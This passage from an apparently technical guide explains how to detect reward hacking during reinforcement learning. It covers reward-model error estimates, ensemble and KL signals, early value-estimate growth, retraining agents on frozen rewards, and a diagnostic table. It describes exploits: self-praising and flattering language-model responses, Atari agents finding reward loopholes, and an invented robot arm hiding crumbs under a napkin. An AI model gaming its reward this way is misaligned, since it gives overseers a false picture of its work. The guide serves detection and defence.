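The labels also need to come from a source that does not share the reward model's biases. The self-praising model of Wang and colleagues scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, while the same training without the bonus gave 33.3. On another benchmark, judged by a language model, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, probably because the judge shared the reward model's biases.

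When reward models' errors are measured against labels with random noise, as in the estimate by Afrin and Shihab, the noise looks like an error that all the models share. Measuring the errors against two references with independent noise, such as an answer key and a person's labels, avoids this, because the covariance between the two sets of measured errors contains only the reward models' own error.

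### Cheaper signals and what they miss

Ensemble disagreement needs no labels, but it misses errors that all the networks share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models jointly judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but it kept rising after true accuracy started to fall.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a policy for one reward model does not necessarily raise its score under another trained on the same data. This suggests tracking the policy's scores under a second reward model that is not used to train it. If those scores stall while the training reward climbs, the policy is exploiting quirks of the training reward. If both climb, the policy may be improving, or it may be exploiting an error that the two models share.

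Distance from the labelled data is another readily available signal, usually measured by the KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit a rare feature while barely changing this number. Suppose the starting model opens 1% of its responses with a flattering phrase and the trained policy opens all of them that way. If nothing else changes, the divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6, however long the responses are. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the true reward collapsed only once the divergence passed about 200, so an alarm set at that level would not go off. The same survey describes an index that instead flags responses whose internal features in the reward model are extreme outliers. Neither measure distinguishes a harmful change from an improvement, since a better policy also has to move away from the old one.

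### Early growth of the value estimates

If a value estimate exceeds the largest possible predicted return, the critic is faulty, but the run can waste a lot of computation after that point before it fails. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether early growth in value estimates predicts which runs will fail.

The evidence comes from 612 runs on five simulated robots, in which the critic trains several times for each step of experience. The extra training makes better use of the data but often destabilises large critics. A training guard stopped a run if the critic's loss exceeded 100 million, if the average size of its value estimates exceeded a million, or if either was no longer a valid number. The warning signal was the slope of the logarithm of that average size between steps 5,000 and 15,000.

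With four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant, all within 80,000 steps. Bu and colleagues measured the forecast by its AUC, which is the chance that, given one run the guard later stops and one it does not, the forecast ranks the first higher. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Signal at step 15,000 | AUC on Walker2d | AUC on Ant |
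|---|---|---|
| Slope of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Size of the value estimates | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Dormant units, which output almost nothing, predicted failure no better than chance here, although developers often watch them as a sign of a failing network. On HalfCheetah, critics with more than three quarters of their units dormant kept learning, and the guard stopped none of them.

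The warning came early, since after step 15,000 the estimates of a typical stopped run still grew 122-fold on Walker2d and 389-fold on Ant before the guard stopped it. Growth slows down, so extending the early slope as a straight line predicts failure too soon. On Walker2d the line reached the danger level a median of 32,000 steps early. A rule that aborted runs with steep slopes correctly stopped 22 Walker2d runs, wrongly stopped 6 and missed 9, and saved about a tenth of the computation.

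A run can go wrong without triggering the guard. All 64 Walker2d runs reached average estimates above 10,000, while the best return in a typical run was about 450. The estimates were far above real returns in every run, and the slope mainly showed which runs would fail first.

Bu and colleagues also trained 32 pairs of Walker2d runs, with and without layer normalisation in the critic. Layer normalisation prevented the explosion in this setting. The guard stopped none of the runs with it and 17 of those without it. But in the 15 pairs where the guard stopped neither run, the policy trained with layer normalisation got only about a third as much reward as the other.

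The critics were unusually wide, with 2,048 units per layer, and had no normalisation. With the usual 256 units and smaller batches, the guard stopped none of 24 Walker2d runs, even at 16 updates per step, though these runs lasted only 40,000 steps. For another algorithm, TD3, the forecast was no better than chance. All the rewards came from the simulators, so the study does not show how the signal behaves with a learned reward. A learned reward that rises as the agent improves would also raise the value estimates, so a developer should compare the growth of the two.

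The method is still attractive because every critic update already computes the estimates, whereas the eigenvalue test needs gradients for many pairs of inputs. When a language model's critic has a bounded output, explained variance measured against full returns is more informative than the size of its estimates.

### After training: a new agent on the frozen reward

A reward model that worked for one agent may have worked only because people corrected it during training. A developer can test this by training a new agent from scratch on the frozen reward model, as McKinney and colleagues did. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports the same test in nine games. The original agents first imitated human demonstrations, then learned from a reward model that received up to 6,800 labels during training. A program supplied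 most of the labels from the hidden game score.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although it had a finished reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the runs mentioned earlier, where it found loopholes that raised its predicted return while its game score fell sharply. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, people could mark an exploit as bad once it became common, though scores sometimes fell temporarily.

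They had also compared predicted and true rewards on the play of successful agents. In Montezuma's Revenge the two matched well when a program supplied the labels, but this was one of the games where a new agent exploited the frozen reward. Agreement on one agent's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that another agent won't find errors to exploit.

The test's results can also be misleading. A new agent may fail because the reward model's training data lacks labels on clumsy early behaviour, as McKinney and colleagues suspected, even if the first agent's policy is good. It may also fail because of its own learning algorithm. Even with a correct reward, an agent can behave badly if it explores too little or its training stalls, a problem Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap. If the new agent succeeds, that shows only that an agent of that strength found no loophole in that run.

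### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return rises while fresh labels stay flat or get worse | The policy exploits the reward model | Label the highest-scoring behaviour, refit and see whether the gap closes |
| Value estimates pass the largest possible predicted return and keep growing | Value divergence | Swap in the true reward on a small task |
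| Value estimates stay within that limit but are impossible under the true reward | An accurate critic of a wrong reward | Label the states with the highest values |
| Predicted return and fresh labels fall together | Policy collapse from a poor critic, oversized updates or a bug | Return to a checkpoint and change one of these at a time |
| Both stay low from the start | The agent never finds the reward, or the scores barely differ | Start episodes near the goal and measure the spread of the scores |
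| A new agent fails on the frozen reward | A loophole, or too few labels on early behaviour | See whether its predicted return is high, which points to a loophole, or low |

The swap test reruns a small version of the task with the true reward in place of the learned one and changes nothing else. For language models, mathematics problems with known answers are a convenient choice. If the value estimates still diverge, the problem is in value learning, and more labels for the reward model will not help. The collapse that Yuan and colleagues studied was a value-learning failure of this kind, because the reward came from a rule-based checker rather than a learned model.

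If the values diverge only with the learned reward, the reward contributes to the problem, but the test does not show how. The reward model may change too often, produce unbounded outputs, or lead the agent to states that the critic has not learned to evaluate. Freezing the reward model and limiting its output range, one at a time, can help distinguish between these explanations.

The true reward needs the same average and spread as the learned one, because Ibarz and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward. The test also needs several random seeds. In the paired Walker2d runs, 15 of 32 plain critics stayed stable purely because of their seed. One stable run with the true reward would therefore be weak evidence, but at that rate the chance of five stable runs in a row is only about 2%.

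### An invented run

This example and its numbers are invented. A team trains a simulated robot arm to clear crumbs from a table. The reward model scores each step from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.99, so no predicted return can exceed 100. Every 100,000 steps, people score 100 random moments on the same scale.

| Steps | Predicted reward | Average label | Ensemble disagreement | Average value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
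| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 28 |
| 200,000 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 43 |
| 300,000 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 60 |
| 400,000 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 76 |

The differences between individual predictions and labels have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error of each gap is 0.04. The gap of 0.21 at step 300,000 is about five times that, and the team should have stopped training there. The disagreement between the networks hardly changes, which means that they share the error. A constant reward of 0.78 per step would give a discounted return of 0.78/(1 − 0.99) = 78, close to the critic's estimate of 76, so the critic is correctly estimating the return from the rewards it is given.

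These symptoms match the first row of the diagnostic table. The team labels the 50 highest-scoring moments and finds that in 41 of them the arm has pulled a napkin over the crumbs. The first training data had no examples of a napkin covering crumbs, and every network scores a covered table as clean. As a precaution, the team also runs the swap test on a smaller table, using the simulator's crumb count as the reward. In all five seeds, the values stay bounded and the arm clears the crumbs.

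The team adds 300 labels of covered crumbs, refits the reward model, recomputes the stored rewards and resumes from step 200,000 with a new critic. The predicted reward reaches 0.60 and the average label 0.57. The team then freezes the reward model and trains a new agent from scratch. This agent reaches a predicted reward of 0.66 but an average label of 0.35, because it has learned to push the crumbs under the rim of a plate, which the first agent never tried. After 200 more labels, another new agent reaches a predicted reward of 0.63 and an average label of 0.60, a difference within the error of the labels. A stronger agent might still find a third hiding place, so the team keeps scoring a small sample of the arm's work once the arm is in use.
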